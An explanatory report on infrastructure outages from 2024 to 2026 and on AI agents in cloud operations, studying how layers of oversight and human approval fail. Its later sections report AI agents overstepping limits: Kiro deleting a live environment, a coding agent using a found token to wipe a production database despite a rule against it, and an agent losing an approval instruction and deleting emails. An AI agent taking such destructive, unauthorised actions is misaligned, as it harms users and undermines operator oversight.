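CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security monitor that runs on its customers' computers. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe and block other programs. An error there can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 an update to Falcon crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). They were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

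The cyber insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage disrupted one in four Fortune 500 companies and cost them $5.4 billion in total, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to identify disrupted services at 759 US hospitals. Most of the nearly 1,100 disrupted services were non-clinical or could not be classified, so the number of hospitals is a poor measure of harm to patients.

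CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of detection rule that was defined with 21 fields, although the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field. One of the new rules on 19 July required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

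CrowdStrike's file checker, which was meant to catch bad updates, compared each new rule with the definition, which listed 21 fields, instead of with the number of fields the code supplied, so it passed the rule. The automated tests also missed the mismatch because they all used a wildcard in the last field. This was a common-cause failure among oversight layers, since adding more tests of the same kind would not have helped.

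The checker may also have made the company less careful. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" as one reason for releasing the rules, along with earlier tests and several successful releases. CrowdStrike did not try the rules on a small group of computers first. Its AI models, by contrast, are released with new versions of the Falcon software, which the company tries on its own machines and then with early adopters. Customers can also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

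CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

Cloudflare's software detected a bad file and crashed anyway, whereas CrowdStrike's checker approved one, so a better file checker would have only partly protected either company. A staged release tests what a file does to real machines, so it can catch a mistake that the checker's designers also made. A person or program must still notice the damage before the next stage begins.

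### Failing open and failing closed

A filter fails closed if it blocks everything when it cannot do its job, and fails open if it lets everything through. Cloudflare's services did some of each on 18 November:

| Service | What happened when it failed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Bot filter, newer software | Closed, because the software crashed | Visitors got error pages |
| Bot filter, older software | Stayed in service with every score at zero | Sites that blocked bots by score turned people away |
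| Access, a login service | Closed | Most people could not log in, but nobody got in unchecked |
| Email Security | Kept delivering mail with less information | Less accurate spam detection, but no critical harm |

Failing closed was right for Access, because a login check that admits everyone is worthless, but it was hard to justify for the bot filter. *Code Orange* identifies two places where traffic could have continued. The program reading the file could have fallen back on tested default values, or the main software could have let requests through when the filter failed. Cloudflare says that with the default values, customers would at worst have lost some recent fine-tuning.

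Failing open has its own risks, as some customers found when they bypassed Cloudflare. ThousandEyes saw websites begin switching to their own servers at about 11:48, when Cloudflare's status update acknowledged the problem. The social network X switched at around 13:40 and became reachable again, though a connection from Tokyo took 112 milliseconds instead of 1.2. These websites also lost Cloudflare's protection against attacks. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several well-known sites went without it for about eight hours. Turner suspected that some developers had become careless about security flaws because they relied on Cloudflare to block attacks, much like the overcompensation Sagan describes. One company saw a huge increase in logged activity and was still working out how much of it was malicious, which is evidence of exposure but not of a break-in.

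As with any oversight layer, the choice between failing open and failing closed depends on whether a false trip or a missed detection does more harm. For a security filter, it also depends on whether an attacker can cause the failure. If bot operators could crash the filter, failing open would give them a reason to do so.

Cloudflare has since adopted a third option, called failing stale, in which the software keeps using the last file that worked. If there is no such file, it fails open or closed, depending on the product. This seems clearly the best first choice for a file that changes every five minutes, since the previous version will be nearly as good. The old file becomes less useful with time, though, and a filter using it can appear to work normally for days. Operators still need an alarm for when updates stop, which FirstEnergy's operators lacked in 2003.

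### Further outages during the repairs

On 5 December, before Cloudflare had finished its fixes, another outage affected 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare was increasing how much of each request its firewall could examine, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers rolled out this change gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off with a kill switch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. The kill switch took effect across the whole network within seconds.

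Staff had used the kill switch safely before, but never on a rule of this type. This time it triggered an error that had been in the older traffic software for years. The newer version was unaffected, the reverse of what happened in November. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) approves of kill switches but warns, as Perrow did about safeguards, that they can create new kinds of failure. This outage did not involve the AI model, so speed of deployment was the more important factor common to both outages.

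In November, Cloudflare said it was critical to distribute the bot filter's file rapidly. A month later, *Code Orange* said that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Cloudflare planned to release settings in stages, as it already did with code, and to replace risky manual work with automation.

Part of that plan caused the next outage. Staff had been removing customers' internet address ranges by hand at customers' request, and engineers wrote a clean-up program to take over the job. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the program requested a list of ranges awaiting deletion but left one setting in the request blank. The server returned every range, and the program began deleting them. As in the Amazon outage, an automatic clean-up removed records that were still in use.

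An engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 ranges, which made the services on them unreachable. The damage would have been worse if the program had deleted everything at once. Full recovery came more than six hours after the outage began, because some customers had also lost the settings that linked their addresses to Cloudflare's products. At 19:19 Cloudflare advised customers to restore their addresses through the dashboard. Laravel, whose cloud platform relied on the service, tried about 20 minutes later and found the option locked (Laravel, 2026). The platform was back online at 21:57.

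Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, observes that cleaning up is always risky because engineers can rarely be certain that something is no longer in use, but that leaving everything in place is risky too. In the manual process, a person looked at each request, but the process that replaced it had no equivalent check on how much it was deleting. Cloudflare planned to add a circuit breaker that stops changes when they happen too fast or too broadly, much like Amazon's limit on health checks.

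### What the repair programme changed

Cloudflare announced in spring 2026 that it had completed the programme. Most changes to its internal settings now go out in stages through a new system called Snapstone, which monitors the effects and reverses a change that causes trouble. Some services run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and free customers receive changes first. Staff have backup ways to log in to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using these backups in April.

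Failing stale and removing unnecessary dependencies simplify the system during an emergency. Snapstone adds a layer, but it replaces arrangements that each team previously had to build for itself. The backup logins help staff during an outage but also give an attacker more routes to try, so Cloudflare has to guard them as carefully as the normal ones.

The company has also written mandatory engineering rules, and AI reviewers check all its code against them and send possible violations to people. One rule forbids the shortcut that let the traffic software crash in November. Cloudflare says that enforcing such rules earlier would have kept the code that caused the November and December outages from going into use. That is plausible, because engineers wrote the rules with those two mistakes in mind, but it is weaker evidence that the rules would catch new kinds of mistakes. Cloudflare gives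 no figures for how many violations the AI reviewers miss or how many of their warnings are false.

The outage record cannot show whether the programme worked. Surfing Complexity calculates that if 12 plane crashes a year happened at random times, the probability of exactly one in each month would be about 0.005%. Random events often cluster, so two outages in three weeks did not prove that Cloudflare was getting worse, and a few quiet months would not prove that it had improved. The size of each failure may be more informative. *Cloudflare* (2026), from outages.live, lists a partial dashboard outage on 26 November 2026 that did not affect stored copies of websites or the security features on Cloudflare's network.

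## The US outages of November 2026 and patches for flaws found by AI

Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 began with an urgent defence against a newly disclosed security flaw. By November 2026, organisations across the United States were installing far more of these defences. Within a week, outages hit Microsoft 365, the air traffic network, JPMorgan Chase and the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA). Toropin and Tucker (2026), in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*, reported on 17 November that nobody had attributed any of the outages to an attack.

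An AI model that searches software for security flaws is an oversight layer, since it checks other parts of a system. Several officials and executives said that such models had found so many flaws that the rush to repair them caused some of the outages. By their account, the AI worked as intended and controlled none of the systems that went down, but it found flaws faster than people could safely fix them.

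| Date | What failed | Stated cause | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365, including email and Teams | A hidden Windows defect, exposed by heavy load | Microsoft |
| 13 November | Radar feeds and radio links for air traffic control | A flood of data from two sites; later, incompatible routers | The FAA; later its contractor, L3Harris |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's online banking | A software bug in hardware on its own premises | A JPMorgan spokesman |
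| 17 November | The NSA's classified internal network | "Routine maintenance"; later, patching of PHP, a language that runs many websites | The NSA; later Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence |
| 17 November | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update | Apple |

United Airlines and Workday, which supplies payroll software, also had outages. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) attributes the series of outages to a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug. Goldstein, a cybersecurity professor and former Pentagon official, calls all of this routine work on live systems. The disaster-recovery test was itself a form of oversight, like the safety test at Chernobyl.

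### The case for blaming patches

A patch is a change to a program that fixes a flaw. Once a flaw becomes known, attackers look for systems that still have it, so owners want to install the patch quickly. But a patch can break something that relied on the old behaviour, so staff normally test it first. AI models have sped up the search for flaws much more than the testing of patches. As patches pile up, staff test each one less and install more at once, often on old systems. When something breaks, they have more recent changes to check for the cause.

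The number of patches has grown. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November and says that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, up from about 170 a year earlier. The November update fixed nearly 1,100. Forlini's *A failure of implementation* (2026) reports that Bank of America has 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors patching flaws that Anthropic's AI model Mythos exposed. These figures show that technical staff are under pressure, but not that the pressure caused any particular outage.

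The evidence linking the outages to patches for flaws found by AI is mostly what people said. Clayton told interviewers that institutions were patching and upgrading outdated systems, and that taking systems down and bringing them back up sometimes causes trouble. Clayton added that AI can scan systems more quickly and so finds more flaws, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that AI was putting organisations under enormous pressure to patch flaws immediately, "often all at once". A spokesperson for Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and to the "banking outages". Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, also blamed real-time security patching for recent banking glitches, according to *Bank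 of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026).

The broadest version of this explanation came from three anonymous people, who told the Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had given it to members of Congress in private. A congressional official told the paper that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for". *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes this remark at greater length than Stanciuc does.

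These statements may not be independent. Warner's committee oversees the NSA, so Warner could have learned of the patches from the same briefings the Washington Sun described. Banks also have some reason to prefer this explanation, because urgent security work sounds better than an ordinary mistake. Still, Clayton and Moynihan run organisations that do this patching, and both said so on the record.

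Other officials denied a common cause. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the outages "completely unrelated". Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that the outages were separate and associated with maintenance and technical changes (Matishak, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, 2026). Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the Washington Sun's central claim misleading because official explanations contradicted it. It rated the wider idea, that AI-driven patching had overwhelmed old systems, unproven. Senator Chuck Schumer found the timing "too coincidental" and wanted a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official view.

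Both sides could be partly right. If many organisations make hurried changes for the same reason, each can break something different, and outages will be more frequent everywhere without a shared fault. But as with Cloudflare's run of outages, one bad week is weak evidence that the underlying rate has gone up.

### How small risks add up

Suppose, using invented figures, that each patch independently has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage. The chance of at least one outage from n patches is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The last column shows the same calculation if better testing cuts the risk of each patch to 0.01%.

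| Patches | Chance of an outage at 0.1% per patch | At 0.01% per patch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 170 | 16% | 2% |
| 1,400 | 75% | 13% |

With eight times as many patches, staff would have to cut the risk of each one to about an eighth to keep the overall risk the same, but rushing is likely to raise it. If hurried testing doubled the risk per patch to 0.2%, the chance of at least one outage from 1,400 patches would be 94%.

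Neither assumption holds in practice. Changing the core of an operating system is riskier than changing a rarely used program. Microsoft's 1,400 fixes cover its whole range of products, and customers install many of them in bundles, so no organisation makes 1,400 separate changes in a month.

Patches may not fail independently, for two reasons. They can interact, and 1,400 patches have 979,300 possible pairs, 68 times as many as the 14,365 among 170 patches, although most pairs never affect each other. Patches can also share a weakness, for example if staff test them all on a machine that differs from the live system. Failures would then tend to cluster, making a month with at least one outage less likely than the table suggests, but a month with several outages more likely.

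The 0.1% figure is a guess. To measure the actual rate, organisations would have to count the patches they install and the outages those patches cause, much as utilities count relay operations and misoperations.

### The air traffic network

At about 15:30 Eastern time on Friday 13 November, radar feeds and radio links became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control flights between airports. The FAA stopped departures nationwide until 20:15. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) gives the agency's account. The network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A modern web service would easily handle that rate, which is 200 to 250 a second, but it destabilised old equipment.

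The excess traffic came from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, which runs the network for the FAA, had been installing a new router at El Dorado. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA then switched off the broadcast function, which sends a message to many devices at once, on the routers where the problem began. As a precaution, it did the same on about 60 similar routers.

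The ground stop was an oversight layer too, and it seems to have worked. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* says the agency ordered it "out of an abundance of caution". About 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time, and all landed safely, helped by the radar feeds and radio frequencies that kept working. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all because of the ground stop. That is a lot of disruption, but it would be hard to call the ground stop a false trip because most of the centres were affected.

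The outage came within days of the FAA's nationwide rollout of SMART, its AI-supported planning system, so people suspected AI. The FAA said SMART was unrelated and does not feed the air traffic control system. Its account is consistent with where the flood started and how L3Harris stopped it.

L3Harris gave a fuller explanation on 30 November. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the company found an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch of one circuit from copper wire to fibre had made worse. The company has taken immediate steps to prevent a repeat, but a lasting fix depends on a software change that it has asked the router's manufacturer to make.

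The manufacturer had earlier said its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer". Each company attributed the fault at least partly to something outside its own work, and L3Harris did not explain why the flood spread to centres across the country. An unnamed person familiar with the inquiry said investigators had not reached a final conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

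If L3Harris is right, the ground stop is a fairly good example of a normal accident, since two routers that each worked alone disrupted a tightly coupled network when combined. But there had been a warning in 2009, when a technician from Harris, which later merged into L3Harris, set up a router wrongly and caused an outage that delayed 820 flights. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy criticised L3Harris for taking too long to find the latest problem, which suggests that better network monitoring could have shortened the outage.

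Neither account involves a patch for a security flaw. The ground stop came from work to replace ageing equipment, and the claim about rushed patches is probably wrong for this outage.

### Microsoft 365

Microsoft's outage lasted almost a full day, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). In its preliminary report, Microsoft traced the defect to a July update and said the outage affected 74 countries, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026).

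According to the final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect existed only in a configuration used by Exchange Online, the company's email service, and made servers stop responding under heavy load. It appeared on 12 November because planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic onto the email servers' gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says these conditions together were within the normal range and would have been harmless without the defect.

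When servers stopped responding, the system automatically redistributed their traffic. This is sensible when one machine breaks, but here it probably increased the load on other servers with the same defect, much as the relay trips of 2003 pushed load onto neighbouring power lines. The defect resembles the hidden failures in relays.

Microsoft said that the outage did not stem from AI, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The July update may have included security fixes, and patching may have been part of the planned maintenance. But the defect was already about four months old, so a rush to patch in November did not create it. At most, patching contributed by taking some servers out of service on a busy day.

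### JPMorgan Chase and the NSA

JPMorgan blamed a software bug and said the problem was not systemic. In *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) quote its spokesman as saying that other banks noticed slow transactions only when dealing with JPMorgan. They also report that Bank of America's and Citigroup's own services were working, but Forlini counts Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks that had outages that week. Some customers may have blamed their own bank for a payment stuck at JPMorgan.

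Rushed patching could well have caused the JPMorgan outage, since patches can introduce bugs, but the public evidence does not establish that it did. JPMorgan did not say where the software bug came from, Warner's spokesperson did not say which bank had installed which patch, and Moynihan runs a different bank.

The evidence is much better for the NSA outage. The agency said only that its network had suffered "temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance. Clayton linked the outage to PHP patching, and a source familiar with the situation told Matishak that this was correct. Logging in put the most strain on the network, so the agency staggered its employees' arrivals while the network recovered. By 20 November the network appeared to be fixed, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

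Matishak could not establish whether AI had found the flaw that the NSA was patching. However, Goldstein writes that AI had helped to find serious PHP flaws, that attackers were exploiting them within days, and that the NSA told organisations in November to patch at once or go offline. The agency was probably following its own advice, so a patch for a flaw found with AI is a likely cause of this outage, though the NSA's statement used the word "routine", which does not fit well with an urgent patch.

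The NSA also said that its infrastructure has "multiple layers of redundancy", but these would not help against a common-cause failure, such as a faulty patch installed on every copy of a system.

### Leaving flaws open or rushing repairs

Goldstein used to let patches "bake in", waiting for other organisations to find out whether they broke anything, but argues that this is now too risky for anyone. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, also accepts some disruption, and told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully. Steinhauer compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is a nuisance but better than a collapse, and expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems.

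Others see the haste itself as the mistake. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, calls the outages a failure of implementation. An AI model can find a flaw in seconds without showing what else the repair will break, and the person who approves the patch may not know either. Jeff Collins, chief executive of the technology company WanAware, says that "the theoretical risk of a breach" is driving organisations to eliminate flaws faster than they can test and install the fixes.

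Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to VulnCheck figures reported by Clubic. This supports Collins, but the share has stayed about the same while the number of flaws has more than doubled, so the number exploited must have more than doubled too. Owners cannot be sure in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that waiting a week to install a patch gives others time to discover most bad patches, and so cuts the chance of an outage from 0.1% to 0.02%. If a break-in does ten times as much harm as an outage, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in through that flaw during the week is below 0.008%, or 1 in 12,500. A program on an isolated network might meet that condition, but an unpatched PHP server on the public internet would not while attackers were exploiting the flaw.

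Goldstein and Steinhauer are therefore right about flaws that attackers are already using on exposed systems. For other flaws, Collins's caution seems more justified, and 1,400 patches need not all be equally urgent. The NSA's classified network was presumably hard to reach from outside, so the agency may have had more time to patch than the organisations it was advising. But an insider or an attacker already on the network could still have used the flaw, and people outside the agency cannot judge how serious that risk was.

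Waiting a week also works only if other organisations install the patch sooner and discover any faults. Installing each patch in stages avoids this problem, and would have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024. It would not have caught Microsoft's defect, which did no visible harm for four months, unless the engineers had also tested the first machines under a heavy load.

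## AI agents in cloud operations and the human approvals added to them

People installed the November 2026 patches, but in cloud computing, AI agents now also change live services themselves, and several caused damage in late 2025 and early 2026. Companies often respond by requiring a person to approve changes first. Whether that works depends on how well people supervise a system that is usually right, which psychologists were studying decades before language models existed.

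### The Kiro interruption

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows AWS customers their spending, was interrupted for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Two months later the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change the system. Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the service ran. This can be a sensible repair on a test system that no customers are using.

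Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. A second person would normally have to approve such a change, but the engineers involved did not seek approval. Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which it called an access control problem, not an AI autonomy problem.

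Amazon repeated this in a public rebuttal the next day. It blamed a misconfigured role and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said no customer had enquired about the interruption. The newspaper had also reported an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

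Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible, because the permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro chose to do it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted it too, but an engineer who knew that customers were using the environment would probably have looked for a less destructive fix. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. A fair comparison would need a count of the changes made with and without those tools.

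After the interruption, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an AI agent.

### More sign-offs in the retail business

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in a week in March 2026. One stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. A briefing note for an internal meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a run of incidents. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and the later one left out the reference to AI.

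The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that the note also said junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this in Rogelberg's *'Proceed with caution'* (2026), and a company statement called reports of new approval requirements false. Other reports, also based on internal documents, describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. NDTV quotes Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, as promising "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of Amazon's online shop. Amazon probably added checks for a while, but it is unclear whether any applied specifically to AI-assisted changes.

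According to Amazon, only one of the incidents involved AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If this account is correct, the tool only gave advice, like the AI that reviews outage requests for California's grid, and a person already had to act on that advice before it could affect the live system. A senior engineer's approval would have helped only if that engineer knew the wiki was out of date, because a second reviewer with the same information tends to make the same mistake.

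Senior engineers also have the least time to spare. One anonymous Amazon engineer's impression, reported by Nolan (2026) in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, is that people rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". A 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan also cites, found that nearly 30% of senior developers spent most of the time AI had saved them fixing its output, compared with 17% of junior developers. A rule that sends every AI-assisted change to senior staff would add to that load.

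### Two deleted databases

The people involved in two other incidents described them in much more detail than Amazon did.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across login details that did not match. It searched for an access token, a long password that programs use, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and in nine seconds deleted the storage volume that held PocketOS's live data.

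Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

The project's instructions included a rule against destructive actions the user had not requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model writes such an explanation after the event, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. The explanation does show that the rule was available to the model and did not prevent the deletion.

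Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. Railway later recovered all of it. Abdelwahab gives the hosting company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had complained that every Railway token had unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but acknowledges that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that the protection against accidental deletion was flawed. Anyone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly, as the agent did, had no grace period.

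The other case had a person approving the fatal command. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering, and hosts its database on AWS. He manages it with Terraform, a program that builds and removes computing resources and records what exists in a "state" file. He teaches Terraform himself. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he describes how he asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to set up a second website:

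1. The agent advised keeping the new site separate from the old one. Grigorev overruled it to save money.
2. He was using a new laptop without the state file, so Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and prepared to create about a hundred. He had switched off permission prompts, and the agent started before he could react.
3. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates, after showing him a list.
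4. He copied the real state file from his old computer. The agent unpacked it into the folder it was working in, which he did not notice.
5. The agent suggested deleting everything in the state file with one command instead of going one by one. Grigorev agreed, believing that the file still listed only duplicates.

The command deleted the live database, and AWS automatically deleted the database's backups. AWS had kept a hidden copy, which took 24 hours to restore.

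Grigorev doesn't blame the agent. He says the mistake was a process that let it reach production at all. Like the check that preceded the DynamoDB outage of October 2025, his approval was based on a situation that had since changed. He had also overruled the advice that would have kept the two sites separate.

Both companies kept backups that could be lost along with the data they protected, a common-cause failure that careful administrators know about. The agents' actions led to data loss because of this old weakness, and no mysterious interaction is needed to explain either incident.

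### What is different about agents

After the Enactor erased DynamoDB's address, engineers could read the code it had run and describe it in a formal model. Crane's agent searched other files for a token, although nobody had written a step telling it to do so. Testing an agent on thousands of tasks does not give engineers a list of what it may do on the next one.

Written instructions only partly narrow this range. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports an experiment at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. The rate in live operations could be very different, because the 19.2% figure depends on the tasks tested and on how the researchers defined the limits of that authority.

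The same article describes an agent that apparently lost an instruction. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at one of Meta's AI laboratories, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. It had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent seems to have lost the rule when it condensed the mail to fit its working memory. It began deleting emails, and Yue had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone.

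A supervisor watching an agent therefore needs a fast way to stop it and enough time to do so. Nine seconds is hardly enough to read a command, let alone ask a colleague whether a volume is in use, so a useful check on a destructive command has to happen before the command runs.

Companies often give engineers wider access than their daily work requires. This usually causes no harm, because engineers know which systems are live and are afraid of breaking them. Their judgment works as an unofficial layer of oversight. Permissions matter more with agents because an agent that inherits an engineer's permissions does not necessarily inherit that judgment. Abdelwahab similarly observes that people know production and staging are different even where Railway's software treats them alike. Railway has an interest in stressing the agent's part in the deletion, but the point holds for any company with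 generous access rights.

### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how plant operators end up with the tasks that designers could not automate, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Nash applied this argument to software incidents.

Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill, and people keep skills by using them. Someone who has spent years watching a controller may be a beginner again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people build it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

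The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. When an automatic system fails without notice, the operator has no time to prepare this way.

If a company uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, or weigh them faster, the human operator can't check its reasoning as it goes and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Grigorev approved deleting all the duplicates at once because it looked acceptable.

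The Kiro team's use of an AI agent to triage incidents shows both the appeal of such systems and Bainbridge's worry. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. In less than 14 minutes, an agent investigated, ruled out rival explanations, and posted a diagnosis with a recommended next step. The engineer on call read the post, made a decision and typed one sentence.

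This is probably better for customers than a half-awake engineer searching logs alone. But the agent did the diagnosis, which is the work that teaches engineers how the system fails. An engineer who has diagnosed hundreds of faults by hand may notice when a diagnosis is too neat. Someone who joins next year and only reads the agent's diagnoses will have less to compare them with.

Two recent studies suggest that people do lose practice when AI does part of their work, although neither concerns infrastructure. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers complete a task with an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who had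 begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Working without it, these doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they began using AI. That study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop.

Bainbridge recommended regular manual practice and simulator training, but she recognised that nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of. AWS's engineers ran into that limit in October 2025, when they had practised for stalled automation but not for losing the tools they needed to repair it.

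Grigorev was working on two computers at once when he made his mistake, and he had stopped checking what was in the folder. Loss of skill does not explain the mistake, because he knew what the command did.

### Watching automation that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this kind of lapse in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*. Volunteers at a simple flight simulator simultaneously kept a target centred with a joystick, managed fuel, and supervised an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the system missed a malfunction, the volunteers were supposed to notice and step in.

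For some volunteers, the system caught the same share of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 out of 16 or 9 out of 16. For the others, it alternated between the two rates. Volunteers whose system had a constant rate noticed about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose system alternated noticed roughly four-fifths. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

If those averages apply to the more reliable version, a system that always caught 14 out of 16 malfunctions and its supervisor together missed about 8%. The erratic system was much worse at detecting malfunctions by itself, but its supervisor was more alert, and together they missed only 5% or 6%. Improving an automatic system could therefore help less than expected if the supervisor then pays less attention.

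In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they noticed nearly all the failures regardless of how the system behaved. The lapses in the first experiment therefore came from dividing attention between jobs. This suggests that a company should not expect much from an engineer who approves an agent's changes in between writing code and answering messages. It could instead give approvals to someone with no other task during the shift, but that would be expensive.

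The volunteers were not professional operators, and even the better system missed two malfunctions every ten minutes. An agent that makes one disastrous change a year would give its supervisor far less reason to stay alert. But the volunteers had to catch malfunctions as they happened, whereas an approver can read a proposed change for as long as the agent is made to wait.

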